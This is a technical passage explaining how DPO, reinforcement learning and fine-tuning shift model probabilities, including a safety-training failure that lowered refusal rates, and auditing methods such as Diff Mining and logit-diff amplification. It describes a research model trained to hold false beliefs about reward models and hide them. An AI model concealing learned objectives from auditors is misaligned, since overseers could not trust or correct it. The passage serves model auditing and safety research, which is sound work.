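Ren and Sutherland trained six models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public data sets. Every 25 training steps, they scored a probe set built from 500 of the prompts. For each prompt, the set included the preferred answer, the rejected answer, rewordings of both, answers to other questions, random English sentences and scrambled words.

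During supervised fine-tuning, the probability of the preferred answer rose steadily, while that of similar answers rose a little at first and then fell. The probability of preferred answers to other questions in the training set also kept rising, which Ren and Sutherland suggest may be why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts from another.

During DPO, the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers kept widening, as the loss requires, but almost all the scored answers eventually became less probable, including the preferred one. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland took the most probable token at each position of the preferred answer and added up those tokens' log-probabilities. This sum rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight passes through the data. During supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred answer had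 risen less, from −130 to −90 nats.

The top tokens in this sum don't necessarily form text the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preferred answer's preceding words, not from the previous top token. But the sum does show that the distributions became much more peaked, as the theory predicts. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the probabilities of the other answers fall faster. This also fits the theory, because longer fine-tuning leaves the model more confident and the rejected answers less likely.

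Their remedy seems backwards at first. They fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and rejected answers before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down something rare. They then asked two chat models to compare its replies with those of a model trained in the usual way:

| Passes of DPO | Wins according to ChatGPT | Wins according to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
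| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Both judges favoured the new method after DPO, though they disagreed about how much better it was. The method is awkward for safety training because the rejected answer may be harmful, and developers don't want the model to imitate such an answer even temporarily.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes the training step instead. Luo and colleagues attribute squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, because reversed steps make errors grow fastest there. Sharpness-aware minimisation calculates the gradient at slightly shifted weights, which can dampen this growth. Luo and colleagues shifted only the last layer to limit the extra computation.

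When GPT-2 was trained on question answering and Pythia-2.8B on summarisation, the shifted gradient raised the probability of the preferred answers, slowed the fall in probability of the rejected ones and stopped the most confident answers from becoming more probable. If the step is reversed, shifting the gradient in the usual direction makes squeezing worse.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found squeezing in models that read images as well as text. It attributes this to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks well below the preferred ones. DPO makes smaller updates on such pairs, but often not small enough. The finding agrees with Ren and Sutherland's account and suggests that developers should check how probable their rejected answers are before training.

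### How a preferred answer can lose probability

Squeezing alone can't explain every fall in a preferred answer's probability. When both answers in a DPO pair are single tokens after the same prompt, the upward push on one and the downward push on the other cancel for all remaining tokens. If training could set each logit freely, it would raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected token's and leave the rest unchanged, so the preferred token's probability could only rise.

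Training can't set each logit freely, however, because the tokens share a context vector. Suppose a model has to answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", with token vectors (1, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0), and the context vector is (−1, 4). The logits are then 3, 2 and 1. To prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the context vector along the difference between their token vectors, which is (−1, 0). If the token vectors stay fixed, two such moves give:

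| Context vector | No | Never | Yes | Log-odds of No against Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 4) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1 |
| (−2, 4) | 46.8% | 6.3% | 46.8% | 2 |
| (−3, 4) | 11.8% | 0.6% | 87.6% | 3 |

Each move improves the measure that DPO optimises, raising the log-odds of "No" against "Never" by one nat, but the model now outputs "Yes" in 88% of cases. In this example "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving away from "No" and towards "Yes". Real training also changes the token vectors, which directly pushes up the probability of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

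Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability during training. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to answers with a similar meaning and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For answers that are a single token long, they proved that displacement gets worse as the token vectors of the preferred and rejected answers become more alike. The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors point in the direction of the difference between these two vectors.

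They tested this by training three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the preferred token's largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred and rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 85% to 1% | Yes, and other spellings of No |
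| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah, and other spellings of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never, and other spellings of Sure |

The largest drop in probability in the table was harmless, because the model only switched to other spellings of "Yes". A tester who scored only one spelling would have mistaken it for a serious failure. The serious cases occurred when the preferred and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing.

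### Safety training that reduced refusals

Developers who train an already cautious model to refuse more often are likely to create many such pairs. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two replies to every unsafe request in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. The researchers always ranked a refusal above compliance, and used a reward model to choose between two replies of the same type. Both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the requests.

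Razin and colleagues then trained the models with DPO on 85% of the requests. The refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on the held-out requests. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so the developers' usual explanation for such a drop, a trade-off with helpfulness, doesn't apply.

To find the pairs responsible, they developed a similarity score from the model's context vectors. Let A be the sum of the context vectors at every token of the preferred answer, and B the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity score, or CHES, is

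CHES = A · B − A · A

A high score means that the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly, and it predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a general preference data set by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. Training on pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more probable, while higher scores always went with larger falls in their probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final context vectors, did not predict the falls.

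Long rejected answers inflate the score, because context vectors in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted the score for length when they filtered the safety data. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

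Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals drop again. Developers would have to discard most of their data, which may be acceptable if they can easily generate more. Human-labeled SORRY-Bench pairs from a variety of models caused no displacement even without filtering. This suggests that pairing two similar replies causes the problem, although training on pairs of two harmful replies also reduced refusals.

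Squeezing favours whatever is already most probable, while likelihood displacement can favour a token because of its vector, so it is more useful to keep the two apart than to treat them as the same thing, as Luo and colleagues do. Both can happen in DPO on longer answers, because the contexts differ after the first token on which the answers disagree, and the upward and downward pushes then no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland leave open how these pushes interact. The follow-up by Luo and colleagues supports the claim that reversed steps cause unintended falls in probability, but they didn't measure refusals in their tracking experiments, so the evidence for the safety result still comes mainly from two fairly small models.

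### Two directions of KL divergence

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of answers a model gives, which researchers call mode collapse. A common explanation involves the direction of the KL divergence. For a model P and a target distribution Q, the reverse KL divergence, D(P‖Q), averages over the model's answers, so it heavily penalises answers that are rare under the target. The forward KL divergence, D(Q‖P), averages over the target distribution, so it heavily penalises the model for missing answers that are common under the target.

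Suppose the target gives three answers probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. These are the divergences for three possible models:

| Model's probabilities | Reverse, D(P‖Q) | Forward, D(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, 2%, 2% | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| 33.3% each | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 49%, 2%, 49% | 0 | 0 |

Of the first two models, the one with a single peak has the lower reverse KL divergence and the flat one has the lower forward KL divergence, which is why people call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". The third model minimises both because it matches the target, so the choice of direction matters only when the model cannot match the target.

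*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of variety after GRPO training to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. In this account, training reinforces the first successful solution the model finds, and the model stops exploring others. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cause is the target distribution, which is chosen before training starts. A language model is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks, but the targets that developers set often have only one.

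### Why equal rewards don't produce equal answers

Because the optimum under a reverse KL penalty scales each base probability by exp(reward/β), two answers with the same reward keep their base ratio. Suppose the base model gives correct answer A 9% of the time, correct answer B 1% of the time and wrong answers the rest of the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn nothing. The last column shows what happens if B earns only 0.9:

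| β | Correct, equal rewards | A to B, equal rewards | A to B, if B earns 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 9 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 85.8% | 9 to 1 | 13.4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 9 to 1 | 24.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 9 to 1 | 198,000 to 1 |

Weakening the penalty makes the model more accurate but never brings the probabilities of A and B closer together. If their rewards differ even slightly, it also reduces B's probability to almost zero. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that β is often as low as 0.001, so a reward difference of 0.1 shifts the log ratio of the two probabilities by 100 nats.

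Using a forward KL penalty, as GRPO in effect does, doesn't help, because two answers with equal rewards still keep the probability ratio they had in the base model. Training with this penalty also doesn't minimise the forward divergence from any fixed target, so the usual intuition that forward KL covers every peak of the target doesn't apply.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a method that changes the rewards. It picks the correct answer with the highest base probability as an anchor and gives every other correct answer y the anchor's reward plus β × log[P₀(anchor)/P₀(y)]. With β = 0.1, B's reward would rise by 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22, just enough to make B as probable as A.

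To test MARA, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often. In a comparison of reward and entropy at different points in training, MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and kept more variety, with either direction of KL.

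In a separate toy experiment with unequal rewards and a wider range of penalty strengths, the model's probability collapsed onto the best-rewarded answer when the penalty was weak. A strong penalty kept more of the good answers but also gave more probability to bad ones. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in their route-finding experiment.

The evidence for MARA is weaker on open-ended writing. With Qwen3-1.7B, GX-Chen and colleagues counted an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of answer for MARA with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the reverse penalty's gain of 0.18 over GRPO could easily be chance.

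### Does the target explain the whole collapse?

The fixed ratio explains why reinforcement learning doesn't spread probability to neglected correct answers, but not why training often makes them even rarer. If the model had reached the optimum for the task with 1 and 2, the less likely answer would have kept its base share, and no run would have settled on 2. Some runs evidently did, so something in the training process must also contribute.

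Chance in the sampling is a likely reason that rare correct answers become rarer during training. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, trained with 16 replies per prompt. A correct answer with a probability of 1% will be missing from about 85% of such groups, so training rarely reinforces it. A more common correct answer is sampled and reinforced more often, which raises its probability further. As the rare answer becomes less probable, training has even fewer chances to reinforce it.

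d'Aliberti and colleagues conclude that equal rewards don't favour collapse in themselves, and that the dynamics of training cause it. One of the methods they tested, Dr. GRPO, normally runs without a KL penalty, so the direction of the penalty can't be the general explanation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar view and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes get a stronger push. The KL penalty would then no longer have to prevent collapse, only keep the model near its reference.

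GX-Chen and colleagues are probably right about the target distribution, since their result follows directly from the formula. But if a developer corrects only the target, the model could still lose answers during training. *SAGE* (2026) supports the view that reverse KL isn't the main cause of this loss. It keeps the reverse penalty but reshapes the distribution that the penalty keeps the model close to, and it reports better mathematics results on both single and multiple attempts.

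### How much variety models lost in 2026

To measure variety, one has to decide when two correct answers are really different. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems for which a program can check both whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents. The problems cover graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python code, algebra and planning under constraints. Their main measure is the chance that two correct replies give different solutions:

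PCMD = 1 − Σ q(c)²

Here q(c) is the share of correct replies that use solution c. The measure, pairwise correct-mode diversity, is zero if all correct replies use the same solution and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two solutions.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on each of five kinds of problem. The variety of the model's correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In Python, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. If training had reached the exact optimum for equal rewards, it would have multiplied the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, and PCMD, which measures this variety, would not have changed.

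Leading models also concentrate their probability on a few answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got every answer right, but it gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different solutions. There was no earlier version of the model for comparison, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration.

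As a remedy, d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally. This made answers more accurate and more varied in models of three sizes. The method prevents the model from losing those solutions by chance, but it can't help with solutions the model never finds.

### Checks to run during training

Developers can detect all of these shifts by scoring a fixed set of answers at regular intervals. For each prompt, the set should include the preferred answer, the rejected answer, rewordings of both, an unrelated answer and an answer with the opposite meaning. Each answer's log-probability should be plotted separately. Many developers track only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which widens in both healthy and unhealthy DPO runs.

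If the probabilities of the unrelated answers fall together while that of the top token at each position rises, squeezing is the likely cause. If the preferred answer becomes less probable and the opposite answer more probable, displacement is more likely, and the developer should sample replies and count refusals before continuing training. A drop in the preferred answer's probability alone does not prove harm, because rewordings of that answer may have become more probable.

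Falling entropy is an early warning that a model's outputs are losing variety, and it is easy to measure. In the refusal example, the training step that penalizes "Yes" cuts entropy from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. But entropy also falls when a model learns the only right answer to a question, so a drop alone doesn't show whether the model has lost variety or become usefully confident.

The remaining check is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, this is 1 − (1 − P)^K. Suppose a model solves each problem in 20% of attempts before training, and afterwards always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Its success rate on single attempts has risen from 20% to 50%, but its pass@32 has fallen from 99.9% to 50%.

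Pass@K can rise even when a model's correct answers become less varied. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time before training, with its correct answers split evenly between two solutions, and 90% of the time afterwards, with a split of 9 to 1. Over eight attempts, its chance of at least one success (pass@8) rises from 83% to almost 100%, and the average number of different solutions it finds rises from 1.14 to 1.53. Only PCMD reflects the narrowing, falling from 0.50 to 0.18, because it measures variety among the correct answers alone. A developer who cares about variety should therefore use a measure of this kind.

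## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A tester who has both a fine-tuned model and its base can run them on the same text and compare their next-token distributions at every position. The comparison shows where fine-tuning changed the probabilities, even if the tester doesn't know what the training was for. The two models usually agree at most positions, but a change at one or two positions can decide the whole reply. For that reason, the agreement doesn't justify some researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning is superficial.

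### The procedure

The tester feeds exactly the same tokens to both models, including any markers that separate the user's request from the reply. Each model then computes a distribution for the next token at every position. The text is fixed, so a model's prediction at one position has no effect on the tokens it sees later. Three comparisons are common:

- The base rank is the place of the token that actually comes next when the base model's tokens are sorted from most to least probable.
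- The KL divergence compares the two full distributions.
- The logit difference, Δ(v) = z_F(v) − z_B(v), compares the scores of one token v in the fine-tuned model F and the base model B.

Suppose the base model tends to comply with the request in the refusal example, and fine-tuning has swapped the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure":

| First token | Base logit | Fine-tuned logit | Difference | Base probability | Fine-tuned probability |
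|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 3 | 5 | +2 | 11.4% | 83.9% |
| Sure | 5 | 3 | −2 | 83.9% | 11.4% |
| The | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

If the fine-tuned model's reply begins with "Sorry", that token's base rank is 2. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions is 1.45 nats in either direction, and fine-tuning has raised the log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by four nats. Changes in logits between the models, like logits, are meaningful only relative to one another.

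### Which text to use

Comparing the two models on text written by the fine-tuned model shows how its usual replies differ from the base model's predictions. If the tester samples these replies at a temperature of 1 and sums D(F‖B) over the positions in each reply, the average sum estimates the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole replies. Summing D(B‖F) over text sampled from the base model estimates the divergence in the other direction.

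If the fine-tuned model nearly always refuses, its own replies can't show how it would continue a harmful answer that had already begun. The base model's replies do include such answers, but they may miss new behaviors that the other model learned in fine-tuning. A tester who wants to know about both should use replies from both models.

Ordinary web text is a third option. It favours neither model and can reveal changes that spread beyond the training topic, but it may not contain the contexts in which a narrow behaviour appears.

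The decoding method also matters, particularly for the base rank. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing and the top token always has a probability of 60%. Every token in greedily decoded text would have a base rank of 1, but only about 60% of tokens sampled at a temperature of 1 would. The other 40% could be mistaken for a large effect of fine-tuning, so with sampled text the tester should also record each token's rank in the fine-tuned model.

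### Most positions keep the same top token

The finding that fine-tuning leaves most top tokens unchanged comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues' *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They compared three pairs of models with about seven billion parameters: Llama-2 with its chat version, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. In each pair, the fine-tuned model answered requests using greedy decoding, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked each token in the answer. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted otherwise.

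For Llama-2 and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted across 1,000 requests, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. Factual words in an answer, such as "Chihuahua" in a reply about a dog breed, were mostly unshifted. The shifted tokens were often greetings, connecting words and the openings of lists, but they also included "sorry", "cannot" and other words that begin a refusal or a warning.

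The fine-tuned and base models differed most at the start of a reply. As the reply went on, the KL divergence between them fell, and the base model gave a higher probability to the token the fine-tuned model chose. After about five tokens, that token's average rank in the base model's predictions was below 5.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, repeated the analysis after training models on reasoning problems derived from computer programs. They did so separately for supervised fine-tuning and for GRPO:

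| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat version, 2023 | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 2026 | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO, 2026 | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The figures for supervised fine-tuning are close to those from 2023, but GRPO shifted only about two tokens in a thousand. One likely reason is that the supervised examples came from a different model, whereas GRPO reinforces replies sampled from the model itself, which consist mostly of tokens that already had high probability.

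The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised run used about 114,000 examples and the GRPO run used about 10,000 prompts. The starting point also differs from the 2023 study's. Zhang and colleagues use "base" for the model before their own training, and one of their three starting models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, could already reason.

They also argue that the shifted words show what the model learned from each method. After supervised fine-tuning, these words included "requested" and "allowed", which occur in problem descriptions. After GRPO, they included "count" and "sum", which seem closer to the reasoning itself. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a word like "sum" can appear in a calculation or in a description of one.

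### Is fine-tuning superficial?

Lin and colleagues took their results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a base model already has the knowledge it needs and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the style of an assistant. To support this further, they gave base models a system prompt and three fixed examples, without changing the weights. The prompted models matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat on the team's own set of 1,000 instructions.

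The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can also do much of what fine-tuning does for ordinary requests. But the change from fine-tuning may still be large in ways that matter for safety. In the refusal example, suppose the reply is 500 tokens long and the two models are identical after the first token. Then 499 positions are unshifted, one is marginal and none is shifted, and the average KL divergence is only 0.003 nats per token. Yet with the same invented rates of harmful continuations as before, fine-tuning cuts harmful replies from 76.9% to 11.7%.

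The results of Zhang and colleagues also indicate that the share of shifted positions is a poor guide to how much training has changed a model's answers. For each of three models, they averaged test scores separately for general reasoning, mathematics and programming. GRPO raised the average more than supervised fine-tuning in eight of the nine cases, although it shifted far fewer tokens.

The agreement also depends on the prefix, the part of the reply before the position being compared. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, the fine-tuned model always wrote the prefix. They note that the base model can complete an answer fluently once given the words "Thank you for asking! The". But the base model might rarely write those words itself, and comparisons at later positions don't measure this.

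If the top tokens differ at 22.3% of positions, they differ about 45 times in a 200-token reply. With greedy decoding, the base model would diverge from the fine-tuned model's reply at the first of these positions, probably within a few tokens. The comparison does not cover the different text that the base model would write from there.

Some of the agreement between a fine-tuned model and its base may have little to do with their shared weights. For example, once a reply contains the first half of a long word, almost any competent model will predict the second half. Comparing the fine-tuned model with an unrelated one of similar ability would show how much agreement to expect without shared weights.

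The base rank also describes only the token that appears in the text. Fine-tuning could make a harmful alternative a million times less likely, or a thousand times more likely, without changing the top token. So a high share of unshifted positions doesn't show whether training removed a rare answer.

### What a single opening can do

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, directly tested how much the first tokens of an answer matter. They forced a base model to begin its answers with a chosen opening, a technique known as prefilling, and let it write the rest. Prefilling doesn't change the model's weights, and it lets researchers study the distribution of what follows an opening separately from the probability of the opening itself.

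To find a good opening, the researchers listed 20 that the base model was already fairly likely to write. With each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 mathematics problems, then chose the opening whose final answers agreed with each other most, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For the base model Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" and a comma.

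Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 42% to 78% with its opening, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained version's. The opening lengthened Olmo's answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length alone doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings led to answers about twice as long as these and accuracy was still lower than the base model's with no opening.

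Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. The probability of Olmo's opening rose from 14% to 65% and that of Qwen's from 4% to 58%, increases of 2.4 and 3.5 nats in log-odds. Wang and colleagues also compared the base and trained models position by position, on text written by each. The KL divergence peaked at the opening on both kinds of text and was small afterwards. This answers part of the objection about prefixes, at least for these models.

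They then had one Olmo model start each answer and the other finish it:

| Model that wrote the opening | Model that wrote the rest | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | Trained | 43.7% |
| Trained | Trained | 75.1% |
| Trained | Base | 77.7% |

The base model did at least as well as the trained model when it continued from the trained model's opening. The second row is harder to interpret because the opening ended two tokens after the first blank line, so a short reply from the base model could already contain a wrong final answer before the trained model took over.

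In a last experiment, Wang and colleagues made the opening more likely by changing the weights. They worked out a change to one matrix in the last layer that would raise the opening's log-probability as much as possible while disturbing the layer's output on ordinary text as little as possible. They scaled the change until the opening's probability averaged 95% on ten training problems. After this edit, both models' scores were close to those with prefilling.

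The edit had almost no effect on how well the model predicted ordinary web text. Olmo's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, rose by 0.04%, compared with 0.41% after reinforcement learning.

### How far the result extends

These experiments are strong evidence that, for some base models, most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from choosing a better opening for the response. They support the view that training can work by making a model more likely to use an ability it already has. But they are also evidence against calling such a change superficial, because opening with "Okay" looks like a purely stylistic choice and is associated with a gain of about 36 percentage points.

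The effect depends heavily on the model and the prompt. None of the tested openings helped Llama-3.1-8B. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 18.7% without an opening and between 15.3% and 16.8% with one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already wrote full solutions, gained only two or three points. Qwen3-14B's opening lowered its score on programming problems from 86.3% to 82.6%.

All the main comparisons also used reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Commercial models go through several rounds of training, which may add abilities that no short opening would bring out. With the opening, Olmo's instruction-tuned version gained only 1.6 points and its reasoning version lost 0.1. Base and trained models with equal average scores may also solve different problems.

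Wang and colleagues traced the effect to Olmo's training data, in which 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples from a late stage of pretraining begin with "Okay". They repeated a shortened version of that stage with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". When answers started with "Chicken", accuracy was 2.4% after training on the original data and 37.2% after training on the edited data.

The edit cut the probability that the model would write the old opening, "Okay", after the blank line from 15% to about one in two million. But when the researchers supplied the word, the model still reasoned and scored 38.3%. A tester who only sampled replies might have concluded that the model could no longer reason from this opening. The study also found that openings affect how often a base model refuses harmful requests, though the concentration of refusal in the first tokens is a separate topic.

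### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for studying a fine-tuned model whose training goal is unknown. The method searches for words that fine-tuning has made more likely even in unrelated text. For example, a model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score than the base model does in an article about something else.

The simplest version has four steps:

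1. Take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. Run both models on every context and compute the logit difference Δ(v) for every token in the vocabulary.
3. In each context, record the 100 tokens with the largest differences.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the 100 with the highest counts.

The 30,000 lists contain three million entries. If these were spread evenly across a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token would appear about 23 times. A token that fine-tuning boosted in every context would appear 30,000 times.

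Diff Mining doesn't take into account how probable a token is. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its logit rises by 6.9 nats relative to tokens whose probability hasn't changed. Diff Mining can detect this change, although the token would almost never appear in a sample and would add almost nothing to the KL divergence. Adding a constant to all of one model's logits doesn't affect the ranking, since the order of the differences within a context stays the same.

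Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had built for practice in auditing. Those researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as recipes containing chocolate, and then to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining found words related to about a third of them. "Kotlin", which relates to a belief about a feature of the Kotlin programming language, ranked fifth, and "chocolate" ranked eighth.

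An auditor who finds a related word is still far from finding the bias, though. "Chocolate" is a useful lead, but an auditor who saw only "math" could hardly guess that the model believes reward models prefer replies that reassure users that maths is difficult. Kocher and colleagues also already had the list of biases when they matched words to it. The biases cover so many subjects that a few of the vaguer matches could be chance, but "Kotlin" and "chocolate" are so specific that chance is unlikely to explain why both appear in the top ten.

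The choice of text affected which biases the comparison revealed. Spanish and multilingual texts brought out words for colours, which matched a bias about colour words in Spanish replies. Grade-school mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of text, particularly if a behaviour might depend on the language or subject.

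The researchers also compared Diff Mining with an earlier method that uses differences in the models' internal activations. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data makes the training goal harder to detect, so they tested mixtures with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. Diff Mining produced more relevant words at every ratio, and an AI agent given those words made better guesses about the training goal. Another language model judged both the words and the guesses, so the exact scores are less reliable than the ranking of the two methods.

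When a model has learned several things, one list can mix them. A second version of the method therefore groups tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, it separated baking words from programming words. It also found a group of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. This version uses the size of the differences as well as their order, so a constant added to one model's logits could affect the result.

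Diff Mining requires both models' logits for the whole vocabulary, and the models must share a tokenizer. It is therefore practical for developers and people who study open models, but someone who only has access to an API that returns a few log-probabilities can't use it.

### Logit-diff amplification

Diff Mining produces a list of words, but an auditor may want to see the behaviour itself. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, proposed a way to make it more frequent in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). The method later became known as logit-diff amplification. It exaggerates what fine-tuning changed and samples replies from the result:

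z_α(v) = z_F(v) + α × [z_F(v) − z_B(v)]

The number α sets the strength. A value of 0 gives the fine-tuned model and −1 gives the base model, while positive values continue past the fine-tuned model in the same direction. The program applies the formula at every token, then uses the softmax as usual. For two tokens a and b, the log-odds also move along a straight line:

log-odds_α = log-odds_F + α × (log-odds_F − log-odds_B)

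Suppose fine-tuning has accidentally raised the logit of "Yes" in the refusal example from −2 to 0 and left the other three at 5, 3 and 2:

| Strength α | Logit of "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (base model) | −2 | 0.08% |
| 0 (fine-tuned model) | 0 | 0.57% |
| 1 | 2 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 23.7% |
| 3 | 6 | 69.6% |

The same method can reveal much rarer answers. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a one-token answer from one in ten million to one in a million, each unit of α adds 2.3 nats to its log-odds, and α = 6 brings it to even odds. A rare behaviour gets no boost if it is equally likely before and after fine-tuning.

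If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β has brought the fine-tuned model to its optimum, applying the formula to whole replies gives the optimum for a penalty of β/(1 + α). For example, with β = 0.25 and α = 1.5, the result is the distribution that training with β = 0.1 would aim for. But as with temperature, applying the formula one token at a time doesn't generally give the same result as applying it to whole replies.

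Aranguri and McGrath aimed the method at behaviours that appear only occasionally after training, which standard tests often miss. Kocher and colleagues say it makes such behaviours appear more often. Anthropic included a section on it in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the safety report released with the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences to find hidden behaviours, and combines this with a method that uses the difference between the two models' weights. It argues that a plain comparison with the base doesn't isolate the unusual changes an auditor is looking for.

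At high strength, the text loses coherence. Fine-tuning makes many small, accidental changes to the logits, and the formula multiplies these along with the change of interest. Suppose implausible tokens together hold 3% of the fine-tuned model's probability, and the accidental changes to their logits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The average weight of these tokens then grows by a factor of exp(α²/8). If the weights of the plausible tokens don't change, the implausible ones would hold about 5% of the probability at α = 2, 19% at α = 4 and 74% at α = 6.

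In this example, the exponent grows with the square of α for the accidental changes but only in proportion to α for the intended one. An auditor therefore has to look for a strength high enough to bring out the behaviour but low enough to keep the text readable. Kocher and colleagues point out that such a strength may not exist if the relevant tokens start out extremely improbable. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text from the amplified logits.

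A harmful reply at α = 3 doesn't show how often, if ever, the fine-tuned model would write it in practice at α = 0. The auditor can compute the reply's probability under the fine-tuned model, but that covers only one wording. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often rare harmful behaviours occur by mixing a model's logits with those of a less safe variant.

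## Deciding whether an answer was removed or made rare

A developer who claims to have removed a harmful answer from a model could mean any of three things, and each needs its own test:

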